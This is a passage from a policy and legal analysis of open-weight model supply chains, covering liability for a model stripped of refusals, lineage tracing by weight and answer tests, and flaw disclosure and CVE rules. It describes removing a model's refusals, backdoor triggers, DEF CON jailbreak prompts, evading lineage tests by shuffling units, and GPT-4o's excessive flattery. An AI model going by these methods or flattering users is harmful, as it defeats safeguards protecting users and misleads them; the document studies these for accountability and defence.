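A developer can try to settle who answers for a modified model through a licence that forbids harmful uses and requires modifiers to pass on the ban. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a use policy for only 21.2% of them, while 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow nearly any use. The 21.2% excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

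A hidden use policy rarely binds anyone, because a contract needs some form of agreement and American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that users can see only by following a link. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms linked at the bottom of a shop's web page, because he had not clicked to accept them and had no reason to notice them. A separate use policy may also contradict the licence. Apache 2.0, for example, grants broad rights to use and modify the work, which leaves little room for a ban added elsewhere.

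A copyright licence could work without agreement, because anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the owner's rights. But the weights would have to be protected by copyright, and Chae and colleagues think they probably aren't, because copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the weights. If they are right, people can copy the weights without permission, and the developer must rely on a contract that binds only those who accepted it.

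Each further copy makes the contract harder to enforce. The hobbyist may have clicked "accept" on Alder's page. The compressor's script probably clicked nothing, the archivist dropped the model card, and Quill found a file with no terms attached. Laufer and colleagues found that licences drift towards permissive terms, which suggests that restrictions are often lost this way. Even if the contract bound Quill, Alder would be unlikely to discover the breach. Dana couldn't normally enforce the ban herself because she isn't a party to the contract.

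Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence that includes the use policy, and a required acknowledgement at download. This would bind the first downloader more firmly but do little about mirrors, whose visitors never see the original page.

Licence terms can still give a host grounds for a takedown, and in a lawsuit they could serve as evidence of what Alder consented to and what care it took. A ban on removing refusals would help Alder more here than its ban on harassment, because the hobbyist didn't break the harassment ban merely by editing the file.

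### Who could pay Dana

Suppose Quill launched its app in Germany in January 2027, so the new directive applies. The table compares Dana's position there with her position in an American court, assuming she can prove which model Quill used.

| Defendant | Under the directive | In an American court | Able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Unlikely, unless easily removed refusals count as a defect | Possible, but the alteration and the crime stand in the way | Yes |
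| The hobbyist | Excluded if the upload was non-commercial; German fault law still applies | Possible, as the tag shows what the hobbyist knew | Probably not |
| The compressor | Probably excluded, and compression is rarely a substantial change | Weak claim | Probably not |
| The archivist | Probably excluded, and changed nothing | Weak claim | Probably not |
| Quill | Yes, if the app was defective | Strongest claim after the customer | Only with insurance or savings |
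| The customer | Not a product claim, but liable under ordinary law | Liable | Perhaps, if anyone can identify them |

If Quill is insured, Dana has a reasonable chance of compensation. If Quill has closed and the customer used a false name, the people she can most easily blame have no money, so she would have to claim against the solvent company, which has the best defences. The directive makes liable parties jointly responsible, so Dana could collect the full amount from any one of them, but this helps only if a court finds a solvent party liable.

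If Quill were a large company, the outcome would change more than it would under any rule about modification. A large company could pay compensation, and under the directive it would be liable for the free model inside its product. Small firms with little to lose have less reason to test what they download, and the directive does not require them to carry insurance.

The drafters expected some victims to go uncompensated. Article 8(5) lets member states use schemes "preferably not funded by public revenue" to compensate people who can't recover damages because nobody is liable or the liable parties are insolvent. A levy on firms that sell products built on AI models would meet that preference. But no country has to create such a scheme, and without one Dana would pay for her own treatment.

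## Tracing which model came from which

To sue Alder or the hobbyist, Dana has to prove that Quill's app ran a version of their model. Quill can't tell her, because it knows only a file name, and the archivist left out the model card, which might have had more information. An investigator could look for three kinds of evidence. Declared lineage is an uploader's statement about a model's origin. Signed lineage is such a statement with a cryptographic signature. Inferred lineage is an expert's conclusion from examining the model itself.

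### What uploaders declare

An uploader to Hugging Face can name a model's base model in the structured data at the top of its model card. The site uses this entry to link the two models' pages and to label the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a compressed version. The field is optional, and the uploader can enter any model's name.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face listed a base model and only 7.1% listed their training data. A blank base-model field may be accurate, because a model trained from scratch has no parent, but a visitor can't tell whether a parent was left out. A listed parent may also be wrong. These surveys measure what information is missing and what changes between parent and child, but not how often the listed parent is wrong, because that would require comparing the models themselves.

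Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of them, or about 48,000. Some of these changes are allowed, but many probably aren't. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the original terms. Yet when the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms.

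More often the licence simply disappears. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) compared parents and children by type of change:

| Type of change | Parents with no licence | Children with no licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
| Merging | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |
| Compression | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |

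Software that writes model cards probably explains part of this. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". A training program that writes the card may leave the licence blank, and a hobbyist may never read the card.

More of the record is lost when someone builds a model into a product. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that restrictive licence terms disappeared in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that licences written for machine learning, which often ban uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of such steps.

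On Hugging Face, a model's card usually contains both its licence and its lineage. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 97% of models and datasets kept their licensing information in the card, and 3% in a separate licence file. An archivist who copies the weights without the card therefore usually loses the record of both.

The base-model field also has no category for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this kind of influence in any standard way. Without that disclosure, a downstream user can't tell where a model's tendency to refuse or comply with requests came from.

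Incomplete records can still be useful to a host. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used the declared links between models and datasets to look for models without safeguards. One model's card didn't mention safeguards, but it named a training set of harmful examples, which revealed that the model lacked them. Starting from 1,218 known cases and some labelled datasets, the researchers' software classed 11,598 of the 17,104 language models in a graph as uncensored. The researchers tested 84 of these, and all were uncensored.

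That is a good result for precision, but it doesn't measure how many such models the software missed. The definition is also very broad. It covers Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that never had safeguards to remove, so a host could not use the list of 11,598 as a takedown list.

### What a signature proves

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models. It hashes each file in the model and lists the hashes and file names in a manifest, which the signer signs with a private key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one weight has changed.

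A company can sign with its own key. An individual can log in with an existing account, such as email, and receive a certificate that expires within minutes, while a public log records the signature.

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled that key or account signed exactly these files. It doesn't prove that they made the model, that the model is safe, or that the description is true. The hobbyist could validly sign the version of Alder-8B that refuses nothing, and the account that posted the fake Privacy Filter could have done the same with its files. A signature would have protected visitors only if they had checked that the signer was OpenAI.

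Signing only the files doesn't record lineage either. Alder's signature on Alder-8B fails as soon as the hobbyist edits the weights, and a failed check doesn't show where the edited file came from. To record it, the hobbyist would have to sign a statement such as "I made the file with this hash from the file with that hash". This would still be only the hobbyist's word, but it would be hard to deny later. A statement from a neutral party would be better. For example, if the catalogue's own servers did the compression, the host could sign a record of the input and output files.

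A component list, or bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of what went into a piece of software. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. A list for the compressor's 4-gigabyte file could name the hobbyist's model as its parent, Alder-8B as its grandparent, the compression program and the licence for each. *Don't Trust the Label* notes that both formats can record the full chain but that nothing fills them in automatically. Someone who leaves the base-model field blank is unlikely to write a longer document by hand. Signing the list shows that nobody has altered it since, but doesn't show that it was accurate when signed.

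If the archivist only renamed the compressor's file, the file's hash still matches the original. Once somebody has changed the file's contents, the hash no longer matches, and an expert has to infer the file's origin from the model itself.

### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so a developer could swap unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, without changing the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately would develop similar units in the same positions only by chance. A fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order because further training only adjusts the existing weights.

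Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test:

1. Take the same layer from both models and compare every row of weights in one with every row in the other.
2. Pair up the rows, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is how far each unit's partner is from the same position.
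4. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of so close a match between unrelated models, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

With four units, a perfect match gives r = 1, and swapping the two middle ones gives r = 0.8. Four units would line up perfectly by luck once in 24 tries, so a perfect match between them proves little. The models in the study had about 11,000 units in each of 32 layers, which makes a perfect match by luck practically impossible.

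The researchers ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama-7B. It identified all 69 related pairs, each with a p-value too small for the computer's standard number format (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). One of the models, Llemma, had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount originally used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2. It did not falsely link two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starting points.

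Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but defeats this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs up the units twice, using a different set of weights each time, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling has to reorder both sets of weights in the same way to keep the answers unchanged, so the pairings still agree. This version also works on models of different sizes, and the researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. The test still detected the relationship after they had retrained single layers from scratch.

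The second version has no mathematically guaranteed error rate. Its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like ordinary p-values, but 141 pairs are too few to show whether it goes wrong once in a million times.

Merging should not hide a model's family, because a weighted average of related models keeps their common order. But for the same reason, it would be hard to use the test to identify which members of the family were merged. The test can't distinguish between parents, children and siblings. It also treats a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher if the distilled model started from its own random weights. That definition is reasonable for tracing files, but it wouldn't help a developer who objects to somebody copying its model's behaviour.

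### Comparing the answers

If a model is available only through an app, as Quill's is, an investigator can't see its weights and has to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares the model's answers with those of its supposed parent and those of a control group of models that are not its ancestors.

The tester writes random prompts that could continue in many ways, avoiding ones like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would finish identically. The tester gives every model the same prompts and records only the first token of each reply. The tester counts how often the suspect's token matches the supposed parent's and how often it matches each control's. Some matches are normal because all these models have learned the same languages. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the supposed parent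 only if their tokens match significantly more often than the suspect's tokens match those of each control.

Suppose Quill's app agrees with Alder-8B on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. The gap of 12 percentage points is about 5.6 times its standard error, far too large to be luck. If the app had agreed with Alder-8B on only 320, the gap would have been about one standard error, and the test would not have found a significant difference. With ten controls, the tester makes ten comparisons, so each must meet a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

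With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the true relationships in two collections with more than 600 models in total, and 90–95% of the parents it named were correct. Using more prompts found more relatives but also produced more mistakes, because the test then picked up small similarities between models that merely had similar training.

The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random, 55% of the test's findings were correct in the collection of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% in the more varied one. Two coding models will agree with each other more than with four chatbots, even if they are unrelated, so an opposing lawyer would first challenge the choice of controls.

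Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) got much worse results from the same method in *Stemma*. They tested it on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, including merged, compressed and distilled versions. With the threshold set to wrongly flag no more than 1% of the unrelated pairs, the method found only 19.4% of the related ones. Much of the trouble came from formatting. Chat models wrap each prompt in extra text, while base models usually receive it plain, which changes the first word of the reply. When the researchers gave every model plain prompts, the method of Nikolić and colleagues ranked the pairs slightly better overall than their own.

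The researchers' own method, Stemma, checks whether two models make the same unusual mistakes. It selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model usually doesn't. It then asks the suspected descendant each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counts how often it makes the same mistake as the parent. At the 1% threshold, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs.

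This is a big improvement, but 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs is fewer than seven, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be twice as high. The "distilled" models in the test started from the weights of the parent that Stemma was meant to identify, and were then trained on the answers of another model, the teacher. Identifying the parent doesn't show that Stemma could identify the teacher. Zhang and colleagues also did not test Stemma against people who know the question set and train their model to answer differently.

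### Searching three million models

Suppose Alder asks the first catalogue's host to find every undeclared descendant of Alder-8B. There are 1,000 of them among 3 million models. The host uses a test about as good as Stemma, which finds 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models.

The test finds 900 of Alder-8B's 1,000 descendants. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 2,999,000 models, which is 29,990. Only 2.9% of the 30,890 flagged models are therefore descendants. If the host removed every flagged model, it would delete about 33 unrelated models for each descendant.

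This is the same test that looked accurate on 770 pairs, but about one pair in eight was related in that study, compared with one model in 3,000 here. For half the flagged models to be real descendants, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.03%. For 95% of them to be real, it would have to fall to about one in 63,000, and 672 unrelated pairs are too few to establish a rate that low.

A host can do better by narrowing the search first. It holds the files, so it can discard every model whose layers are a different size from Alder-8B's. This would miss descendants whose layers had been made smaller, but suppose it leaves 30,000 models, including all 1,000 descendants. The same test would then flag 900 descendants and 290 other models, so about three-quarters of the flagged models would be descendants.

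The host could also compare the weights directly. Related models produce such small p-values that it could set the threshold at one in a trillion and expect practically no false matches by chance, even across the whole catalogue. Other mistakes would still be possible. For example, if Alder had built its model on another company's, that company's other derivatives would match Alder's model without being derived from it.

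Comparing answers makes more sense when there is only one suspect. A positive result from this test multiplies the odds of descent by 90 (90% divided by 1%). If other evidence had narrowed Quill's model to ten equally likely candidates, only one of them from Alder's family, a positive result would raise the odds from 1:9 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. Starting from odds of 1:2,999, the same result gives the 2.9% probability above.

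### The accusation against Upstage

A public dispute in South Korea shows how a similarity score can mislead. The government was funding companies to build AI models from scratch, and one entry was Upstage's Solar Open 100B. On 1 January 2026, the chief executive of another Korean startup claimed on LinkedIn that it was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The evidence was a 96.8% similarity in parts of the models' LayerNorm parameters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

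These parameters are short lists of scaling factors, a tiny part of the model. The factors are often positive numbers of similar size, and any two such lists will look alike on a common measure called cosine similarity. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 99%, although their numbers don't rise and fall together. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives a correlation of −0.5.

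Upstage answered the next day with a briefing for about 70 industry and government officials, which around 2,000 people watched online. Digital Today reported that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Kim called the similarity a statistical illusion. He accepted that Upstage could borrow design ideas from other models, but said reusing their trained weights would not count as building from scratch.

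The analysis *solar vs glm*, published under the accuser's company name, also concluded that comparing LayerNorm parameters can't settle whether one model descends from another. It reported a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and a model known to derive from it, and about 0.02 for an independent model. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute had ended by 6 January with a public apology and technical verification.

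The accuser's mistake was to publish a score without first checking what unrelated models would score. Upstage could refute the accusation within a day because it had kept its records. Early checkpoints are especially good evidence because they show the weights developing from random numbers, which a company that had started from another model would find hard to fake. A hobbyist who trains on a rented machine and deletes everything afterwards could not refute a false accusation this way.

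### What would persuade a host or a court

A model's descent matters to a host only if one of the host's rules depends on it, for example because the parent model's licence forbids certain changes or the host has banned the parent. In the EU, the host also has to give the uploader the facts behind a removal. In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant has to show that a disputed fact is more likely true than not, while German judges have to be convinced beyond serious practical doubt.

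| Evidence | For a removal | In a civil case |
|---|---|---|
| The uploader named the parent | Enough, unless the uploader shows it was a mistake | Strong against that uploader, weaker against anyone else |
| The files have the same hash | Enough, even for automatic removal of copies | Practically conclusive that the files are identical |
| A valid signature | Enough only if the signed statement names the parent | Strong evidence of who signed, unless somebody stole the key |
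| The weights match | Enough, once the uploader has had a chance to explain | Strong evidence of a common origin, but not of which model came first |
| The answers match | Enough to question the uploader, not to remove the model | Useful support for other evidence |

Zhang and colleagues likewise warn against using their own method as the only basis for enforcement. American judges might not let a jury hear about a weak test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether anyone has tested an expert's method, whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it goes wrong. The first version of the weight test does well on the last point because its error rate follows from a proof, while the error rate of an answer test changes with the prompts, the formatting and the controls.

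Courts have seen the base-rate mistake before. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor told the jury that only one couple in 12 million would fit the witnesses' description of two robbers. California's Supreme Court overturned the conviction, partly because even a correct figure would not give the probability that this couple was guilty, since another couple in the area might also fit.

Dana's best evidence is the file on Quill's servers. An American court could order Quill to hand it over before trial. Under the Product Liability Directive, a European court can do the same once she shows that her claim is plausible, and if Quill refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective.

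With the file, her expert might hardly need statistics. If Quill never altered it, its hash matches those of the archivist's copy and the compressor's original. Compression normally gives the same result every time, so the expert can run the compressor's script on the hobbyist's model and check that it produces the same numbers. The usual way of editing out refusals changes only some tables of weights, so the hobbyist's model and Alder-8B would share billions of identical numbers. Upload dates and Alder's own checkpoints would show which model came first.

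If Quill has deleted the file but the app still runs, the expert can compare only the models' answers. Comparing them might show that the app uses a relative of Alder-8B. It probably couldn't distinguish the hobbyist's version from one that somebody else had stripped of refusals in the same way, so Dana might be able to keep Alder in the lawsuit but not the person who removed the safeguards.

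## Reporting a flaw in a listed model

Suppose a tester finds that Alder-8B sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams when it converts a medicine dose, making the dose a thousand times too large. Nobody has attacked the model, and it breaks no law or catalogue rule. The tester needs to reach someone who can correct the model and warn the people using it. Software developers have had a procedure for this for about thirty years, but it relies on conditions that models often don't meet.

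### The steps of coordinated disclosure

In software, coordinated disclosure starts with a private report to the developer. Both sides then keep the details secret for an embargo period, often 90 days, so that attackers can't use the flaw before a fix exists. The developer then releases a corrected version. The flaw receives a public identifier, usually a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The developer also publishes an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and explains what to install instead.

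A private report needs a recipient, but the uploader may be a pseudonymous user who lost interest a year ago, or someone who used a script to compress another person's model and knows nothing about how it behaves.

The recipient must then decide whether the report describes a fault. A program with a bug usually fails the same way every time, but people expect a model to make occasional mistakes. If Alder's model card states that 99% of dose conversions are correct, one wrong answer doesn't disprove the claim. If the tester picks 1,000 conversions at random and finds 40 wrong, the claim is almost certainly false, because a 1% error rate would produce about 10 wrong answers, give or take 3. If the tester tried 50,000 conversions and sent in only the 40 worst, those 40 would not be evidence against the claim.

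An embargo on the dose error would protect nobody, since there is no attacker to hide it from and patients would be at risk during the delay. Secrecy makes more sense for a hidden phrase that makes a model write insecure code. But people will keep running old copies of that model for years, so publishing the phrase at any point would endanger some of them.

The fix is the hardest step to transfer to open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively, and OpenAI restored an earlier version for everyone. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Correcting a model may also require retraining, and each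 derivative keeps the fault until someone corrects it.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, sorted 753 security discussions among developers on Hugging Face and GitHub by problem and solution. They found that fixes for problems in models and data were scarce and often indirect. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that downstream users can apply, without retraining, to models that have lost some of their safety training through fine-tuning. Such a patch could help a firm that must otherwise choose between using a doubtful derivative and blocking it, but it wouldn't correct an error such as a wrong dose.

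### What counts as a flaw

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts the software procedure to models. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Developers must therefore say on the model card what the model is for, how well it should perform and which known problems they won't fix. A finder submits sample inputs and outputs that contradict the card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may see the developer's confidential data. Software keeps the samples from accepted reports and reruns them on later versions of the model. When enough people use a model for something the card doesn't mention, that use comes into scope too.

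This definition suits a model that makes mistakes by nature, and the panel means the developer isn't the only judge. But it gives developers a reason to keep their documentation vague, because a model can't fall short of promises its developer never made. Cattell and colleagues themselves call the card of one Mistral base model too sparse for their process. About a third of the models on Hugging Face have no card, so under this definition they could hardly have a flaw until many people had adopted them for some purpose.

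The idea was tried in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The Allen Institute for AI offered its language model OLMo as the target, with a model card whose claims were deliberately too ambitious. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report that 495 people submitted 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400. Judging each report was like a small peer review, and the judges sent most reports back at the first stage, commonly because they showed a single failure of a known kind rather than a pattern.

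The judges then offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants submitted so many single prompts for getting around the model's safeguards that the judges stopped paying for those after a day. One security engineer, who had relied heavily on such prompts, was frustrated by the change but learned to show patterns and left with $2,350.

Many of the reports turned out to be about how the organisers had connected OLMo to a separate safety filter. When the filter flagged a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. A catalogue's users connect such parts themselves, so a reported flaw may exist only in one person's setup.

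### Where a finder can send a report

Reports made with Hugging Face's report button are public, so finders can't use it to keep a flaw private until it is fixed. They can email the company instead, but may not know that. A user called Jo, who had possibly found a security problem, asked whom to contact in a forum post titled *Where can I report security problems?*, because posting it in public "might not be so clever". AIKosh, the Indian government's catalogue, takes complaints through support tickets. The bounty site huntr has offered up to $3,000 for weaknesses in model file formats, with a review within 45 days, but said in *New top bounty* that it couldn't confirm when a finding would become public or whether it would get a CVE number.

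In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one OpenAI form to 53 on one from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list. Developers accept reports only about their own systems, and there is little sign that they pass these reports on to competitors whose models may have the same fault. Someone who finds a flaw and wants every affected developer to know must therefore fill in a separate form for each one.

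*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, proposes standard flaw reports, a centre to distribute them, and a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban outsiders who test in good faith. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how distribution could work. Each report would carry tags, so Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

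Safe harbour matters most for models used through a company's website, where the company can close a tester's account. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need an account to test them, but may still breach the licence. Generating child abuse images is a crime, so no developer can promise testers immunity for it.

FLARE-AI puts much of the 2025 proposal into practice. It is a single form with six required fields, and the finder can send the report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. It stores no copy of the report, and it directs anyone reporting child abuse material to the proper authorities without accepting the material. Hugging Face and other organisations helped develop it. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so a finder can use the form to notify Alder, but it cannot automatically notify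 the makers of Alder-8B's derivatives.

### CVE numbers and model weights

The dose error would probably not get a CVE number, because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The organisations that assign numbers may not refuse one just because the product is AI. They may assign one to a product that someone has altered to make it malicious, which could include a model with a hidden trigger, but not to general-purpose malware.

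Nvidia wants to keep most models off the CVE list. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through. Nvidia also argues that weaknesses common to all models, such as a tendency to leak training data, don't need a separate CVE number for each model. It allows a possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights.

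The argument is sound when one fix to the surrounding software protects everyone. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) reported a fault in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a malicious model run code even when the user had switched that off. Correcting the library stops every such model. But when the fault is in the weights, Nvidia's approach leaves thousands of app builders to find and work around it separately, without a shared name for it. Nvidia's view will matter more if the company completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

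Similarly, under its November 2025 policy, OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to security faults in software it distributes, but excludes model behaviour such as invented facts and ways around its safeguards.

Records of reported faults seem to support this approach. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories related to language models and found mostly familiar software weaknesses, with code injection the most common. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* likewise says that many reported AI vulnerabilities are essentially ordinary ones. This evidence is partly circular, though, because GitHub's advisories cover software packages and so leave out faults in a model's behaviour.

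The dose error therefore needs an identifier from another source. An incident database or the catalogue itself could issue one, provided that other catalogues used the same identifier.

### How package registries warn users

Software registries automatically connect an advisory to the people it affects. OSV, a database and format started by Google, records the package's name and the range of faulty versions, for example from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.3.1. GitHub publishes its advisories in the same format. When a programmer installs JavaScript packages with npm, npm sends the registry a list of every package and version in the project, including those that other packages depend on. The registry returns any matching advisories, and npm prints a warning. The programmer can then run "npm audit fix" to install corrected versions where they are compatible.

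A catalogue has only some of the data this requires.

| What a package registry has | What Hugging Face has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version number for each release | A code for each revision, though software often fetches the latest files by default | Advisories that name revisions or file hashes |
| A machine-made list of dependencies | A base-model field that uploaders may leave blank | Reliable lineage |
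| Versions in order, so a fault has a start and an end | Derivatives that branch and change in different ways | A status for each derivative |
| A check when someone installs the package | A warning on the model's page | A check in the software that downloads or loads the model |

Software suppliers already use a format called VEX to report whether a product is affected by a vulnerability, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A host could mark every declared derivative of a faulty model as "under investigation" until whoever modified it updates the status or a test shows whether it has the flaw.

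Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how far warnings reach. Of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged, they found 3,757 named in the public code of 5,040 GitHub projects. One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, appeared in 449 projects and 82 hosted apps. It had 24 declared derivatives, only four of which had moved to the safer Safetensors format. The warning was on the original model's page, which people who use a derivative or an app may never visit.

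These figures don't show that developers ignored warnings, because the study didn't check whether they added each model before or after Protect AI flagged it. Some flagged models are probably harmless. The one that appears most often in the code is a tiny test model from Hugging Face itself.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily before then, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, it must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It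 must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The dose error falls outside these duties because nobody is exploiting it. The duties would be more likely to cover a hidden trigger that attackers had used, but only if the model counts as software, which the Act defines as computer code. Weights are numbers that code uses. A regulator could easily treat them as part of an app that includes them, but it's less clear whether a listing that contains only weights counts as software. In July the Commission published guidance on the Act's scope, including how it treats open-source software and substantial modifications, but Jones Day notes that the guidance isn't binding.

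Even if weights count as software, the hobbyist is probably exempt because they uploaded the model outside any commercial activity. Alder would be a manufacturer if it gave the model away to attract paying customers. A host usually isn't the manufacturer or distributor of the models it lists, because under the Act's recitals, merely hosting products on an open repository doesn't count as making them available on the market. But Hugging Face also writes software, such as the Transformers library. If attackers exploited a fault like the one found in June, the company might have to report it as the library's developer.

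The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, typically foundations, that give sustained support to specific open-source products meant for commercial use, without being their manufacturer. A steward needs a security policy, must cooperate with the authorities and must report exploited vulnerabilities in products it helps to develop, but regulators can't fine it. According to TechTarget, stewards have had reporting duties since September. The Act's wording leaves room for doubt, because the article that extends reporting to stewards is not among those that apply before December 2027.

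Storing three million models does not by itself make a catalogue their steward. A foundation that maintained one open model for businesses might be a steward, but a hobbyist can't be, because a steward has to be a legal entity.

Quill is a manufacturer under the Act if customers install its app on their phones, but a service that runs only on a website is probably outside the Act. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains that component. Quill would struggle to find anyone to tell, because its model file has no model card and came from an archivist who doesn't maintain the model.

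### More reports than anyone can fix

Software maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle, largely because of AI. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the curl project, which maintains a widely used download tool, closed its bounty programme after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026 the company HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for reporting faults in open-source software, because it could not keep up. In the paper's experiments, more than 80 AI agents agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a serious fault, but a single practical test showed that the fault did not exist.

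Real findings also take work. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, speakers said that finding vulnerabilities had become easy, but checking and fixing them had not. AI tools were finding faults in abandoned projects where nobody was clearly responsible. More encouragingly, a speaker from the bank Capital One said that about 80% of its AI-written fixes needed no human changes.

The CVE Program has designed a six-month pilot, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, for leading AI companies that find faults in other people's software. Under the pilot, a person must check each finding, and the company must notify the maintainer before publishing and propose a fix where feasible. If the maintainer's organisation doesn't assign CVE numbers and nobody else has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company may do so.

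A similar rule would help catalogues, where most uploaders can't investigate reports themselves. A host could require automated reports to include a test that anyone can rerun, and could handle reports on the most downloaded models first. It would still have fewer ways to get a model fixed than to get code fixed. An AI tool can rewrite ten faulty lines of code and run the program's tests, but correcting a model can require more training and then a check that nothing else has got worse.

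### The dose error, from report to patient

The tester sends Alder the 1,000 conversions, the 40 wrong answers, the exact revision and the settings. Alder reruns the conversions and confirms the error within a day. It publishes an advisory that week telling people not to use the model for doses, because secrecy would help nobody. Six weeks later it releases Alder-8B 1.1, trained further on correct conversions.

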